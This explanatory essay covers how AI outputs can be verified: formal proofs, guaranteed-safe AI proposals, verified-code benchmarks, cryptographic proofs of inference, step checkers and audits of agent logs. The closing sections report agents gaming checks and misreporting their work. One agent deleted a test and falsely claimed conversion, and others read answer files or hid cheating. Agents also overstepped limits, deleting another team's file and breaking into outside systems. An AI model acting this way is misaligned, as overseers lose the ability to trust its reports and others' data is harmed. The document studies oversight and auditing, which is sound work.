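They also argue that no algorithm could faithfully translate every piece of mathematical prose, because resolving its ambiguities is harder than the halting problem, the provably unsolvable task of deciding whether an arbitrary program will ever stop. This seems to me less worrying in practice than it sounds, because the result is about all possible texts. It is still possible to compare one paper with one Lean file, as they did, though they found the work delicate and very slow.

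Alpöge's release avoided this problem because it had no written proof, as Torres (2026) points out in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*. The problem returns when somebody writes one. A guide like Rubinstein's translates Lean into prose, and Bastounis and colleagues note that translation in that direction is no easier to verify. Any sentence in such a guide could misdescribe the formal proof without affecting whether the kernel accepts that proof, so mathematicians will have to check the guide by following the argument themselves.

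### What the guarantee is

A Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis would guarantee that Mathlib's statement of it follows from Lean's three axioms. The guarantee would cover all complex numbers, including zeros of ζ that nobody will ever compute. It would assume that the underlying logic is consistent, that at least one of the kernels that accepted the proof worked correctly on the machine that ran it, and that people have read the statement correctly. Only the last assumption depends on anyone understanding mathematics, and they would need to understand just a single line and the definitions behind it.

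The guarantee does not depend on Alpöge or Claude. The release came a day after Anthropic's stock-market debut, which drew some comment. Alpöge rejected the cynical explanation of the timing, but who is right about that makes no difference to the theorem. The kernels would have accepted the same files from a swindler, or from a program that had produced them by chance. Their acceptance is therefore not evidence of how Claude arrived at the argument, or of whether the next thing it writes will be true.

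## Can an AI's products be trusted because they come with a proof?

A proof checker's result doesn't depend on who wrote the proof, which makes it useful to anyone who has to run a stranger's software. *Proof-Carrying Code* (Necula, 1997) describes how this could work. The owner of a computer publishes a safety policy, for instance that a program may read only the memory set aside for it. The stranger sends a program along with a formal proof that it obeys the policy. The owner's computer works out from the program and the policy which statement needs proving, checks the proof, and runs the program only if the proof passes.

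The computer must itself work out the statement to be proved, because otherwise the stranger could attach a valid proof about some other program. This also protects the owner if somebody alters the program on the way. Either the proof no longer fits and the checker rejects it, or it still fits and the altered program also satisfies the policy. The stranger has to do the hard work of finding the proof, while the owner only has to understand the policy and trust the checker.

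### Two proposals for AI

Early proof-carrying code came with proofs of modest properties, such as that a program never treats one kind of data as another. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably Safe Systems*, argue that AI will make it practical to require proofs of much stronger properties, because it can find proofs too complex for people. They want processors that won't run code without a proof of safety, and drones and DNA synthesisers that check a proof before they act. Under their proposal, AI may write the code and the proof, but not the checker, and people keep control of the specification, with help from AI.

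Under this scheme, people need to understand the specification and the checker, and they need an accurate model of the hardware and how an attacker might tamper with it. They don't need to understand the AI that wrote the program, trust its motives or follow its proof.

Tegmark and Omohundro expect that the programs people finally run will mostly not be neural networks, which look too messy to verify. A network would learn a task, and then either a language model would write the learned method as ordinary code or researchers would extract it from the weights using mechanistic interpretability. Interpretability would only supply a candidate program, so if the researchers misread the network, the checker should reject the program, provided the specification is good enough to expose the mistake.

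"Provably Safe Systems: The Only Path to Controllable AGI" argues that we can control AI only by building systems that are proven to be safe. The argument rests partly on Gödel's completeness theorem, by which any statement true in every model of a theory has a proof. Since a computer has finitely many states, the paper argues, a safety property without a proof must have a violation that a clever enough AI could find. But a proof can exist and be far too long for anyone to find, so a failed search doesn't show that a system is unsafe.

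The design in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) would allow the AI to remain a neural network, and would add a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. For a self-driving car, the world model would describe mathematically how the car, the road and other drivers behave. The safety specification would define which outcomes are acceptable, such as the car not hitting anyone. The verifier would then prove that the car meets the specification in every situation the world model allows, or put an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't. The world model is needed because most harms happen after the system produces its output, and without one a proof can only relate inputs to outputs. Dalrymple was at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, whose Safeguarded AI programme pursues this approach.

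Neither the AI nor the proof has to be interpretable in this design. Dalrymple and colleagues grade verifiers from 0 to 10 and reserve the top grade for proofs short enough for people to read, but they say grade 9 is sufficient for formal proofs, because people need only understand the checker. People must also understand the specification and, ideally, the world model. A model of an AI's surroundings may be easier to understand than the AI, just as the rules of chess are much simpler than a strategy for playing it well.

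### What a proof about a sorting program covers

Suppose somebody asks an AI for a program that sorts numbers, and specifies only that the output must be in ascending order. Here is a program that passes, in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier:

```
method Sort(a: seq<int>) returns (b: seq<int>)
  ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |b| ==> b[i] <= b[j]
{
  b := [];
}
```

The line beginning with `ensures` is the specification. It requires that whenever position i comes before position j in the output b, the number at i is no larger than the number at j. The program ignores its input and returns an empty list. An empty list has no numbers to be out of order, so the program meets its specification on every input, and Dafny can prove it.

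The specification needs to tie the output to the input, and it is easy to do this too weakly. If the output only has to be as long as the input, a list of zeros will pass. If it only has to contain the same values, the program can turn 3, 1, 3 into 1, 3. Even the two conditions together allow 1, 1, 3. The right condition is that every value occurs exactly as often in the output as in the input:

```
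  ensures multiset(b) == multiset(a)
```

With this line added, Dafny rejects the empty-list program. The specification now allows only 1, 3, 3 as the output for 3, 1, 3, and exactly one output for every other list of whole numbers. A proof therefore establishes what the program returns for every finite list, without anyone needing to know which sorting method it uses.

The proof still doesn't cover speed. A program that tries every ordering until it finds a sorted one also meets the specification, but 20 numbers have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orderings, and checking a billion a second could take 77 years. This is also a problem in practice. The AI system in *AxDafny* (2026) produced verified programs for 52 of 100 medium-difficulty programming problems. When the researchers converted the 52 programs to Python and ran the usual tests, 6 passed, 44 ran out of time and 2 ran out of memory. The conversion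 may have caused some of the delay, but the proofs didn't rule out slow programs.

### How well do AI models write verified code?

In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) use "vericoding" to mean writing a program and its proof from a formal specification. They collected 12,504 specifications and tested nine models. On most tasks, they gave each model up to five attempts and returned the checker's error messages after each failure. They also blocked known ways to cheat, such as telling the checker to assume a falsehood.

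| Language | Best single model | At least one of nine models |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 67.5% | 82.2% |
| Verus (for Rust programs) | 30.9% | 44.3% |
| Lean | 17.9% | 26.8% |

These figures leave out a large set of Lean tasks with weaker specifications. Dafny and Verus pass much of the proving to an automatic solver, whereas in Lean the model must guide the proof itself. The researchers inspected a sample of the successes and judged about 9 per cent of the specifications too weak and another 15 per cent poorly translated. The models had solved those tasks fairly, but the specifications didn't match what the researchers had intended.

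Models have improved a lot since then. In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) reran CLEVER, a benchmark of 161 problems. For each problem, a model reads an English description, writes a formal specification, proves it equivalent to a human-written one, and then writes a program with a proof. The best system in the original study completed one problem, while the best 2026 agent completed 59 by the same standard. The researchers also found that 80 of the human-written specifications were arguably wrong, and CLEVER's creators accepted all of these findings. On the problems whose premises were sound, Sosso and colleagues put the best agent's success rate at 96.2 per cent.

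Larger projects are harder. In *Vero*, Ye, Lou and colleagues (2026) asked agents to write and verify 43 whole code repositories, each with specifications that people had reviewed. Within 90 minutes per repository, GPT-5.5 proved 87.3 per cent of the individual specifications but finished only 27 repositories. In a few cases, agents replaced an efficient algorithm with a slower one that was easier to verify. Agents could also prove that a specification was impossible to satisfy, which exposed several errors in the benchmark. Such proofs can't expose a specification that is satisfiable but wrong, like the first one for sorting.

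Writing the right specification now seems to be a bigger obstacle than proving that code meets it. The clearest evidence comes from *SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026), which tested Claude Opus 4.8 on 500 real issues from open-source Python projects. The model's fixes passed the projects' hidden tests 85 per cent of the time, but the success rate fell to 58 per cent when AI auditors looked for inputs on which those fixes behaved wrongly. When the model received a correct formal specification, about 95 per cent of its fixes passed the hidden tests, and nearly all of those also passed verification. Part of the gain came from the specification revealing which functions to change, but that information alone raised the pass rate only to 88 per cent.

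When Claude had to write its own specification, the pass rate stayed at about 85 per cent. In a separate test of specification writing, only 56 per cent of its specifications passed an audit. Those that failed usually left some of the required behaviour unconstrained, which is the same mistake as in the sorting example, on a larger scale. The auditors were language models, so their verdicts are only evidence, but the pass rates on hidden tests don't depend on them.

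A high verification rate can hide this problem. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) reproduced an earlier method for generating Dafny programs, and Dafny accepted 99.1 per cent of them on a set of simple coding problems. Of the accepted programs, 94.7 per cent had no `ensures` line, so Dafny had checked things such as whether they would eventually stop, but not whether they returned the right answer. The earlier method did not require an `ensures` line, so the mistake is to quote its acceptance rate as a measure of correctness. Vempaty and colleagues' own system requires every program to refer to a separate specification, but 11 to 15 per cent of its verified programs still failed hidden tests.

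### Can anyone specify harm or prove a world model?

Even Ma and colleagues' proofs depend on something like a world model. They couldn't verify every function that a fix relied on, so they wrote axioms describing the unchanged functions and tested those axioms by running the real functions on many inputs. This is a reasonable way to check assumptions about code, but it is much harder to do for a human body or an economy.

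Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, makes this the main objection to both proposals. Physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of symbolic rules for a prover to reason from. Even if they did, Dickson argues, it would be very hard to measure the initial conditions accurately enough to derive strong guarantees.

Proving that a DNA synthesis machine never makes any sequence on a fixed list is feasible, because that claim is about strings of letters. Dalrymple and colleagues count such a proof among the easier early goals. Tegmark and Omohundro also want design software to refuse any biological design that isn't provably safe for humans, which is harder because it requires proving a claim about human bodies. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds compared such demands to asking for a thousand years of progress in microbiology.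 Dalrymple and colleagues concede that even a perfect model of physics would not be enough, because a molecule's toxicity depends on facts about human cells that physics alone doesn't supply.

Social harms are difficult even to define. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice causes harm depends on who follows it and in what circumstances, so the specification would need an extremely detailed world model. A simpler rule would forbid advice that the AI itself believes to be harmful, but checking that rule requires a reliable way to read beliefs out of a network, so the guarantee would depend on interpretability. Developers could also use a measurable stand-in for harm, but a capable AI may find actions that score well on the measure and still hurt people.

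Young, in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, argues that such limits are fundamental as well as practical. One result is that even simplified versions of an AI checking the meaning of its own output are NP-complete, so no known method solves every large case quickly. In the comments on Dickson's post, Omohundro replied to arguments of this type that engineers don't need to verify arbitrary software, because they can design their systems to be verifiable. This is a good answer to worst-case results, but it doesn't answer Dickson, because nobody can redesign human biology to make it easier to verify. Another commenter, who also favours proof-carrying code, called the proposals "wildly unrealistic".

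Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, then an AI proved safe for n steps according to the model is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Over a thousand steps, this bound is 99.9 per cent if ε is one in a million, but only 37 per cent if ε is one in a thousand. But ε has to come from experiment or judgement, not from a proof, and it is hardest to estimate in unfamiliar situations, which a powerful AI is likely to create.

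They also suggest that a model need not predict what people will do. It can allow for a range of behaviour, as long as the proof holds for all of it. This is sound, but the wider the range, the fewer actions the verifier can approve. For example, a car could hardly move if the proof had to allow for any pedestrian stepping out at any moment.

A bolder reply is that if an AI can plan reliably enough to be a serious danger, then world models accurate enough for a safety proof must be possible. That doesn't follow so easily, because the AI's own model might be encoded in weights that nobody can audit. A dangerous plan also has to work only once, whereas a safety proof has to cover everything the AI might do.

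Dalrymple and colleagues argue more persuasively that every approach to AI safety makes assumptions about the world, and that a world model makes those assumptions explicit so that regulators can challenge them. Software can also compare the model's predictions with events while the AI is running, and switch to a simpler backup system if they diverge. They compare today's AI to bridge building in the 1870s, when about a quarter of new bridges collapsed within a decade. Better theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4 per cent per decade. But that theory explained how bridges carry loads, whereas guaranteed safe AI is supposed to work even if nobody can explain the AI.

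## What does recomputing a model's arithmetic establish?

Proving that an AI's actions are safe requires a model of the world those actions affect. Checking the AI's arithmetic is much simpler, because a forward pass is a fixed calculation and every multiplication in it is either right or wrong. The check is also useful in practice, because somebody who sends a prompt to a hosted model receives only text, and a routing service may have secretly passed the prompt to a cheaper model. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) warns that even a high-quality answer is unreliable evidence of which model wrote it.

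### Checking a matrix product without redoing it

Most of the work in a forward pass is multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. To get each entry of the product AB, the computer multiplies a row of A by a column of B, number by number, and adds up the results. If both matrices have 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns, computing the full product this way takes 125 billion multiplications.

In the 1970s, Rūsiņš Freivalds found a way to check a product with far less work. Suppose a server returns C as the product of A and B:

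```
A = | 1  2 |    B = | 5  6 |    C = | 19  22 |
    | 3  4 |        | 7  8 |        | 43  51 |
```

The bottom-right entry of C should be 50. We can test C by picking a column r of random zeros and ones and comparing A(Br) with Cr. If r is (1, 1), then Br is (11, 15) and A(Br) is (41, 93). But Cr is (41, 94), so C must be wrong. If r is (1, 0), A(Br) and Cr are both (19, 43), and the test misses the error.

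Each trial misses an error with probability at most 1/2. Any wrong entry of C is multiplied by one entry of r. Switching that entry of r from 0 to 1 changes the gap between the two sides by the size of the error, so the gap can't be zero both times. Twenty independent trials therefore miss an error less than once in a million. For the larger matrices, each trial takes about 75 million multiplications instead of 125 billion.

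You can run this test without knowing what the matrices mean. It works the same way whether they contain weights that help a model add, weights that do nothing useful, or sales figures.

The test saves no work when B is a single column, as is usual when a model generates one token at a time. *Maverick* (Merbaum, Raeisi and colleagues, 2026) solves this with a random vector that has only a few non-zero entries, so the check needs much less arithmetic. On its own, such a vector would usually miss an error in a single entry, so the method first applies an error-correcting code, which spreads any error across many entries. The encoded weights don't depend on the prompt, so the slow part of the work happens in advance.

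In one system, a server does the large multiplications, while the user's computer checks them and does the remaining steps itself. An ordinary laptop produced 7 to 15 checked tokens per second from Llama 4, a model with 400 billion weights that the laptop could not run alone. The server does almost no extra work, but the method is for models whose weights are public.

### Running the model again

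Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can rerun the model, but a correct rerun often gives a different answer. Computers store fractions to a limited number of digits, so the order of additions affects the result. With three digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, because each 0.4 is lost to rounding, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101. Servers process requests in groups, and the size of the group can change the order of the additions. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which one model gave 80 different answers to the same prompt over 1,000 runs, even though it always picked the token with the highest score.

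Their method, Token-DiFR, allows for this noise. The provider and the verifier first agree on the weights, the number format, the sampling settings and the seed, which fixes the random numbers used to pick tokens. The verifier receives only the prompt and the answer, and runs the whole text through the model in one pass, which is several times faster than generating the answer.

To pick a token, the software adds a random number gᵢ, multiplied by a setting T called the temperature, to the score sᵢ of each possible token i. It picks the token with the highest total. The verifier repeats this calculation and measures how far the provider's token, c, falls short of the highest total:

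gap = maxᵢ(sᵢ + Tgᵢ) − (s_c + Tg_c)

The gap is zero if both sides pick the same token, which happens for more than 98 per cent of tokens. Rounding noise should change the choice only when two totals are very close, so mismatches in honest runs leave small gaps. The verifier averages the gaps over many tokens and compares the result with averages from honest runs.

With 300 tokens, the method almost perfectly separated honest runs from runs of a compressed model that stored each weight in four bits. A small change in temperature was harder to detect in one model when the honest runs came from two kinds of GPU, the processors that run most AI models, because the hardware differences added noise. The method also detects simulated software bugs. Real bugs can go unnoticed for a long time. Karvonen and colleagues mention one at Anthropic that suppressed the most likely tokens for weeks and put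 Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English prompts.

In *TOPLOC* (2025), the provider sends a fingerprint of some of the model's activations with the answer, using 258 bytes for every 32 tokens. The verifier reruns the model and compares activations. In its own tests, *TOPLOC* detected every change of model, prompt or numerical precision with no false alarms. Karvonen and colleagues dispute the result for precision, reporting that *TOPLOC*'s single threshold for all models misses small deviations such as compressed weights. A matching fingerprint also shows only that the text and activations are consistent, not that the agreed sampling rule picked the text. Token-DiFR does check the sampling.

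Both methods give statistical evidence, and both need a verifier who has the weights. (Rerunning a model from an edited chain of thought is a different experiment, which tests whether the written reasoning affects the answer.)

### How to prove a forward pass

A company that keeps its weights secret can't let its customers rerun the model, but it can publish a commitment to the weights. This is a short fingerprint that the company can't feasibly match with different weights. In *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models*, Wang (2025) describes how the company then returns a proof with each answer, which the customer checks against the commitment. A zero-knowledge proof allows this check without revealing the weights.

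Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, explain the two other main tools. One is the sumcheck protocol, which confirms a sum without adding it up. Every entry of a matrix product is a sum, so sumcheck can handle most of a forward pass. Suppose that a prover has committed to four numbers and asserts that they add up to 10:

```
         x = 0   x = 1
y = 0      3       1
y = 1      4       2
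```

The formula g(x, y) = 3 − 2x + y gives all four numbers, and it also has values at other points, such as g(5, 2) = −5. The protocol has two rounds:

1. The prover sends a formula for the column totals, 7 − 4x. The verifier checks that it gives 7 and 3, which add up to 10, and picks a random x, such as 5. At that point the formula gives −13.
2. The prover sends the formula for g(5, y), which is −7 + y. The verifier checks that its values at 0 and 1, −7 and −6, add up to −13. The verifier then picks a random y, such as 2, and uses the commitment to confirm that g(5, 2) really is −5.

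If the numbers didn't add up to 10, the prover would have to send a wrong formula in the first round to pass the check. Two different straight lines meet at one point at most, so a wrong formula almost certainly gives a wrong value at a random x. The prover then has to justify a new false total, and the error carries through to the last step, where the check against the commitment reveals it. Each round halves the number of terms, so a sum of a billion terms needs only about 30 rounds.

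Sumcheck is an interactive proof, a format that has also inspired proposals for AI oversight by debate. Here, the prover and verifier need no back-and-forth, because software calculates the verifier's "random" numbers from everything the prover has sent so far.

Lookups handle steps that go beyond basic arithmetic, such as exponentials. A published table lists every valid input-output pair, and the prover shows that each pair used in the calculation appears in the table.

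These tools work on whole numbers, so the proof covers an integer version of the model. In *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), the integer version of Qwen2.5-32B, a model with 32 billion weights, gave the highest score to the same token as the original at 86.3 per cent of positions in a test text. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, it scored 81.8 per cent, against 83.2 for the original. A company that uses these proofs must serve the integer version, whose test results may not exactly match those of the original.

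### What do current proofs cover, and what do they cost?

Anthropic and outside collaborators released FlashProve, a prototype prover, in November 2026. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports its performance on Llama 4 Maverick, which uses about 17 billion of its 400 billion weights for each token. The provider takes 39 minutes to commit to the weights, and that commitment covers roughly 16 million requests. A client downloads the 6.5 MB commitment once, then one proof per request.

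According to Solberg, a FlashProve proof by default certifies a single token, the one with the highest score after the given text. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply, but by a looser standard. FlashProve does not check random sampling.

With Sable, the verifier receives the prompt, the complete answer and a proof that covers every generated token, including any random sampling and the decision to stop. The client helps set the random seed. Sable proofs are larger and reveal information about the weights, so Solberg intends them for public models and for auditors who can handle the size.

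| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion weights | Qwen2.5-32B, 32 billion weights |
| Hardware for proving | One H100 GPU, 24 CPU cores | One RTX PRO 6000 GPU |
| Text processed per proof | 1,024 tokens | 4,096 tokens |
| Proving time | 59 seconds for one, 223 seconds for a batch of 24 | 92.5 seconds |
| Cost relative to plain inference | 72 to 94 times | 50 times, or about 90 times against faster software |
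| Proof size | 18.8 MB | 141 MB |
| Verification time | 17 to 21 seconds | 19 seconds |

FlashProve processes about 110 tokens per second in batches, but this counts all the text that goes through the model, not only new tokens. With the default setting, a batch of 24 proofs takes almost four minutes and certifies 24 new tokens. Sable's test proof covered 16 new tokens after a long prompt, and Solberg puts its cost at 6.4 cents. That cost depends on the total length and hardly on how much of the text is new.

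Proving times have fallen quickly. In 2024, a system called zkLLM took 986 seconds to commit to the weights of a 13-billion-weight model, then 803 seconds on an A100 GPU to prove one pass of 2,048 tokens through it. Sable is 40 to 64 times faster per weight and token, partly because it uses a newer GPU. An old estimate in *TOPLOC*, which Karvonen and colleagues repeat, implies that a 2,000-token answer would need about 41 days of computation, because it multiplies both of zkLLM's times by 2,000. This was too pessimistic even then, since the provider commits to the weights only once and a single pass over the finished text can cover all of its tokens.

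Checking only part of the computation takes even less work. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026), the server commits to all the activations from a forward pass. The verifier picks a random output neuron and recomputes it from the neurons that feed into it, then picks one of those and does the same, until the path reaches the input. This cuts the proving time from minutes to milliseconds.

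The guarantee is weaker than a full proof's because it covers the use of a substantially different model but not every small error. It also depends on the empirical fact that models with very different outputs have different activations along most such paths, which Anchuri and colleagues tested on an image classifier and on Llama-2-7B. A full proof doesn't rely on this fact. Knowing something about how networks behave therefore reduces the computation needed here, but this knowledge doesn't explain why a particular model acts as it does.

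*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) also uses random samples, but it checks the ordinary floating-point computation, so it doesn't need an integer model. With the default settings, the proof lets a verifier conclude that less than half of the computation, weighted by the compute each part takes, fell outside the permitted rounding error. Lowering that limit from half to a tenth takes about 6.6 times as much proving work.

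### Which model, but not why

A full proof such as Sable's guarantees that the committed weights produced a given output from a given input and seed, provided that the cryptography is secure and the verifying software works. Each request needs its own proof, and the verifier must know the whole input, including any instructions the company placed before the user's message.

The guarantee also depends on whether the model is public. If it is, anyone can recompute Sable's commitment from the weights. A customer of a secret model can tell that the same weights answered two requests, but needs someone with access to the weights to confirm which model they belong to.

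FlashProve's developers used Lean to prove that their protocol is sound, and wrote a verifier in Lean that accepts only statements the soundness theorem covers. But people still have to check the formal statements, and Anthropic does not promise that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code all match, as Pogorelec notes. The prover has not been formally verified, but this matters less for soundness because the verifier checks whatever the prover sends.

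Ruling out a substituted model is useful even to people who care more about understanding. When an outside evaluator tests a model for dangerous behaviour, or researchers trace some of its circuits, their findings are about particular weights. A proof of inference can confirm that a company is still using those weights. Anthropic also suggests that such proofs could help verify compliance with limits on the pace of AI development.

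But the proof does not establish whether the output is true. Claude 3.5 Haiku's correct answer to 36 + 59 and its false account of how it got that answer could both have valid proofs. If an agent reads a false web page and repeats it, the proof can establish that the model wrote those words after reading that page, but Song explicitly excludes the truth of information from outside tools from what the proof covers.

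A valid proof also doesn't show whether anybody wanted the output or what led the model to produce it. If training had taught a model to favour one company's products, each biased recommendation would come with a valid proof, because the bias would be part of the committed weights. An unbiased model might recommend the same product on its merits, also with a valid proof.

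## What does auditing a written trace catch, and what does it miss?

A proof of inference confirms that a model wrote a particular text, but an auditor still has to read the text to judge its reasoning. The auditor can check whether each step is correct or, for an agent, whether the rules allowed it. The audit doesn't show whether the trace is faithful, that is, whether the model used those steps to reach its answer.

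### How to train a step checker

Models write far more reasoning than people can read, so researchers train other models to check it. They call these checkers process reward models because developers often use their scores as rewards to train the reasoning model. Rewarding every correct final answer is simpler, but it also rewards solutions in which two mistakes cancel out.

Much of this work builds on *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), by Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI. They had people label about 800,000 steps from a model's solutions to maths problems, and trained a checker to predict the labels. Then they generated many solutions to each test problem and used the checker to select one. The selected solution had the right answer 78 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent when the checker was trained only on final answers.

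The labelling stopped at the first mistake in each solution, because it is hard to say whether anything after that is correct. Suppose the problem is to work out how many eggs are left if you buy three boxes of 12 and break 6:

1. 3 × 12 = 38
2. 38 − 6 = 32

The second step subtracts correctly, but there aren't 32 eggs left. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) avoids this difficulty by labelling prefixes instead of single steps. A prefix is the problem plus all the steps so far, and it counts as correct only if none of those steps is wrong. Both prefixes here are wrong, and so is any longer solution that starts this way.

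Human labels are expensive, so researchers often generate labels automatically. They commonly have a model finish the solution several times from a given step, and count the step as correct if the model usually gets the right answer. But a model might write 38, correct the mistake and still end up with 30. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) deals with this by having a language model read the step and everything that followed, and mark the step as incorrect if the later reasoning had to repair it.

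A checker that scores steps separately must then combine the scores into one for the whole solution. Lightman and colleagues treated each score as the probability that the step is right and multiplied them together, but one can also take the lowest score. A three-step solution with scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.6 has a product of about 0.49, and a ten-step solution with 0.93 at every step has almost the same product. Taking the lowest score strongly favours the longer solution, with 0.93 against 0.6. Multiplying penalises solutions for having more steps, while taking the lowest score ignores how many steps are slightly doubtful. A checker that scores prefixes needs neither rule, since its last score already covers the whole solution.

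Sometimes a developer needs only the position of the first mistake. *Save the Good Prefix* (2026) describes a training method that bases the reward for a failed solution on the fraction of its steps that come before the first mistake. If a ten-step solution first goes wrong at step seven, that fraction is 6/10.

### Finding the first mistake

Researchers often test these checkers on ProcessBench, a collection of solutions that language models wrote to maths problems. As *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) explains, the checker has to identify the first wrong step or declare the whole solution correct. Its score is 2ab/(a + b), where a is the fraction of flawed solutions in which it finds the first wrong step and b is the fraction of flawless solutions it approves. A checker with a = 0.5 and b = 0.9 scores 64 per cent, while one that approves every solution scores zero because it finds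 no errors.

A checker that works well gives high scores until it reaches a mistake. In an example from *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026), the score stays high for two correct steps and drops sharply at the third, which contains the mistake.

Good step labels still make a large difference. The method in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) beat a standard checker trained under the same conditions by 9.2 per cent, but Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, which was trained on many more step labels, did best overall. A checker trained on automatically generated substitutes for those labels did very badly. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* builds a dedicated checker without step labels, using a general language model's existing ability to judge solutions.

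Most of this evidence comes from mathematics. *LSR-Ben* (2026) extends the test to logic, physics, chemistry, biology and computer science, where a step can follow from the previous one and still be factually wrong.

### Small error rates over many steps

Even an accurate checker can reject most long traces that contain no errors. Suppose it wrongly flags 1 per cent of correct steps, independently, and an auditor rejects any trace with a flag. A flawless trace of 200 steps then passes with probability 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13 per cent. To pass 95 per cent of such traces, the checker could wrongly flag only about one correct step in 3,900.

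The auditor could loosen the rule instead. Suppose the same checker also catches 90 per cent of wrong steps. This table compares three rules for traces of 200 steps:

| Rule | Flawless traces that pass | Traces with one wrong step that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Reject if there is any flag | 13% | 1.4% |
| Allow up to four flags | 95% | 87% |
| Reject only if a second checker agrees with a flag | 98% | 19% |

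Allowing four flags makes the audit almost useless. A flawless trace gets two false alarms on average, so one more flag for a real mistake doesn't stand out.

Adding a second checker gives much better results, but the figures in the last row depend on the two checkers making independent mistakes. Two language models trained on similar text will probably make mistakes on many of the same steps. If their mistakes coincided completely, the second checker would add nothing to the results in the first row.

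With enough time and memory, a proof kernel accepts every correct step, because in a formal language a step either follows the rules or doesn't. Alpöge's 17-million-line proof passed, but it would have had only about a 1 in 24 million chance of passing if the kernel had wrongly rejected one correct line in a million. Ordinary written reasoning leaves gaps, so the checker has to judge whether a competent reader could fill them.

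Loosening a kernel would also be far more dangerous, because one false step can be enough to "prove" anything, as with the Collatz "disproof". In ordinary reasoning, a mistake at step 40 might not affect the conclusion, so it can be sensible to tolerate some flags. But the auditor then has to work out which mistakes matter, which requires following the argument.

The strictest rule in the table also becomes much weaker if the model can submit many traces. One flawed trace has a 1.4 per cent chance of passing, but if a model submits 100 of them, the chance that at least one passes is about 74 per cent. Training a model on the checker's scores creates a similar problem, because it rewards mistakes the checker misses.

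### What an agent's log can settle

An agent's trace also contains actions, such as running a command or changing a file. If software outside the agent's control keeps the log, these entries record what the agent did. The agent's stated reasons and its summary of the work are only text it wrote.

*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), a study of 8,600 real coding sessions, describes an agent that had to update a set of software tests. It couldn't convert one of them, so it deleted the test and reported "Integration Tests Converted" with a tick. Anyone can see that the report is false by comparing it with the file changes. Agents seriously misrepresented their success in about 2 per cent of the sessions.

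A log doesn't always show whether an action was acceptable. In one test by the AI security company Gray Swan, an agent had to free up space in a storage area shared by several teams and deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using. The log can show that the agent deleted the file. To call this a violation, the auditor also needs to know that the file was in use and that the agent wasn't allowed to delete such files. An audit of actions therefore needs a specification, just as a proof does.

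*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared three ways to detect cheating by an AI agent on programming tasks: running extra tests that the agent hadn't seen, asking a language model to judge the trace, and checking whether the agent had edited the test files. The language model was highly effective in clear-cut cases, and the extra tests added little.

What an audit catches also seems to depend on how carefully people look. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) audited 1,518 traces from 22 models on a set of cybersecurity challenges and found cheating in 37.1 per cent of the successful runs that had no instruction against it. For example, models searched the web for published solutions or read the answer from the test software's files. An earlier audit of the same benchmark found cheating in 0.3 per cent of logs, and another found it in 3.4 per cent of successful traces. These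 audits covered different models and didn't all count the same thing, so differences in detection don't explain the whole gap.

An auditor can't rely on agents to admit cheating. Every model that Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested for cheating tried to cheat. According to The Decoder, five models did so in 7.8 to 14.1 per cent of runs. The models often didn't mention the cheating in their written reasoning, and didn't reliably report it when asked.

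### How often do agents cheat?

Differences between models were much larger in Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026. Its cheating test covers 20 models and 25 scenarios built around ordinary tasks. The scenarios use 11 environments, and Gray Swan repeats each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect.

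| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be chance, but small differences mean little. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5, for example, runs from 1.2 to 7.8 per cent. Each figure is also an average over the 25 scenarios, so a model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the others would score 4 per cent. That average would badly mislead someone who planned to use the model for that one kind of task. Like any audit, this one will give rates that are too low if it misses some cheating, and too high if it counts legitimate shortcuts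 as cheating.

Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself, though it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

### Why did the models do it?

In September 2026, Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which covers four cases in which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during security tests. The models were told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left a connection open.

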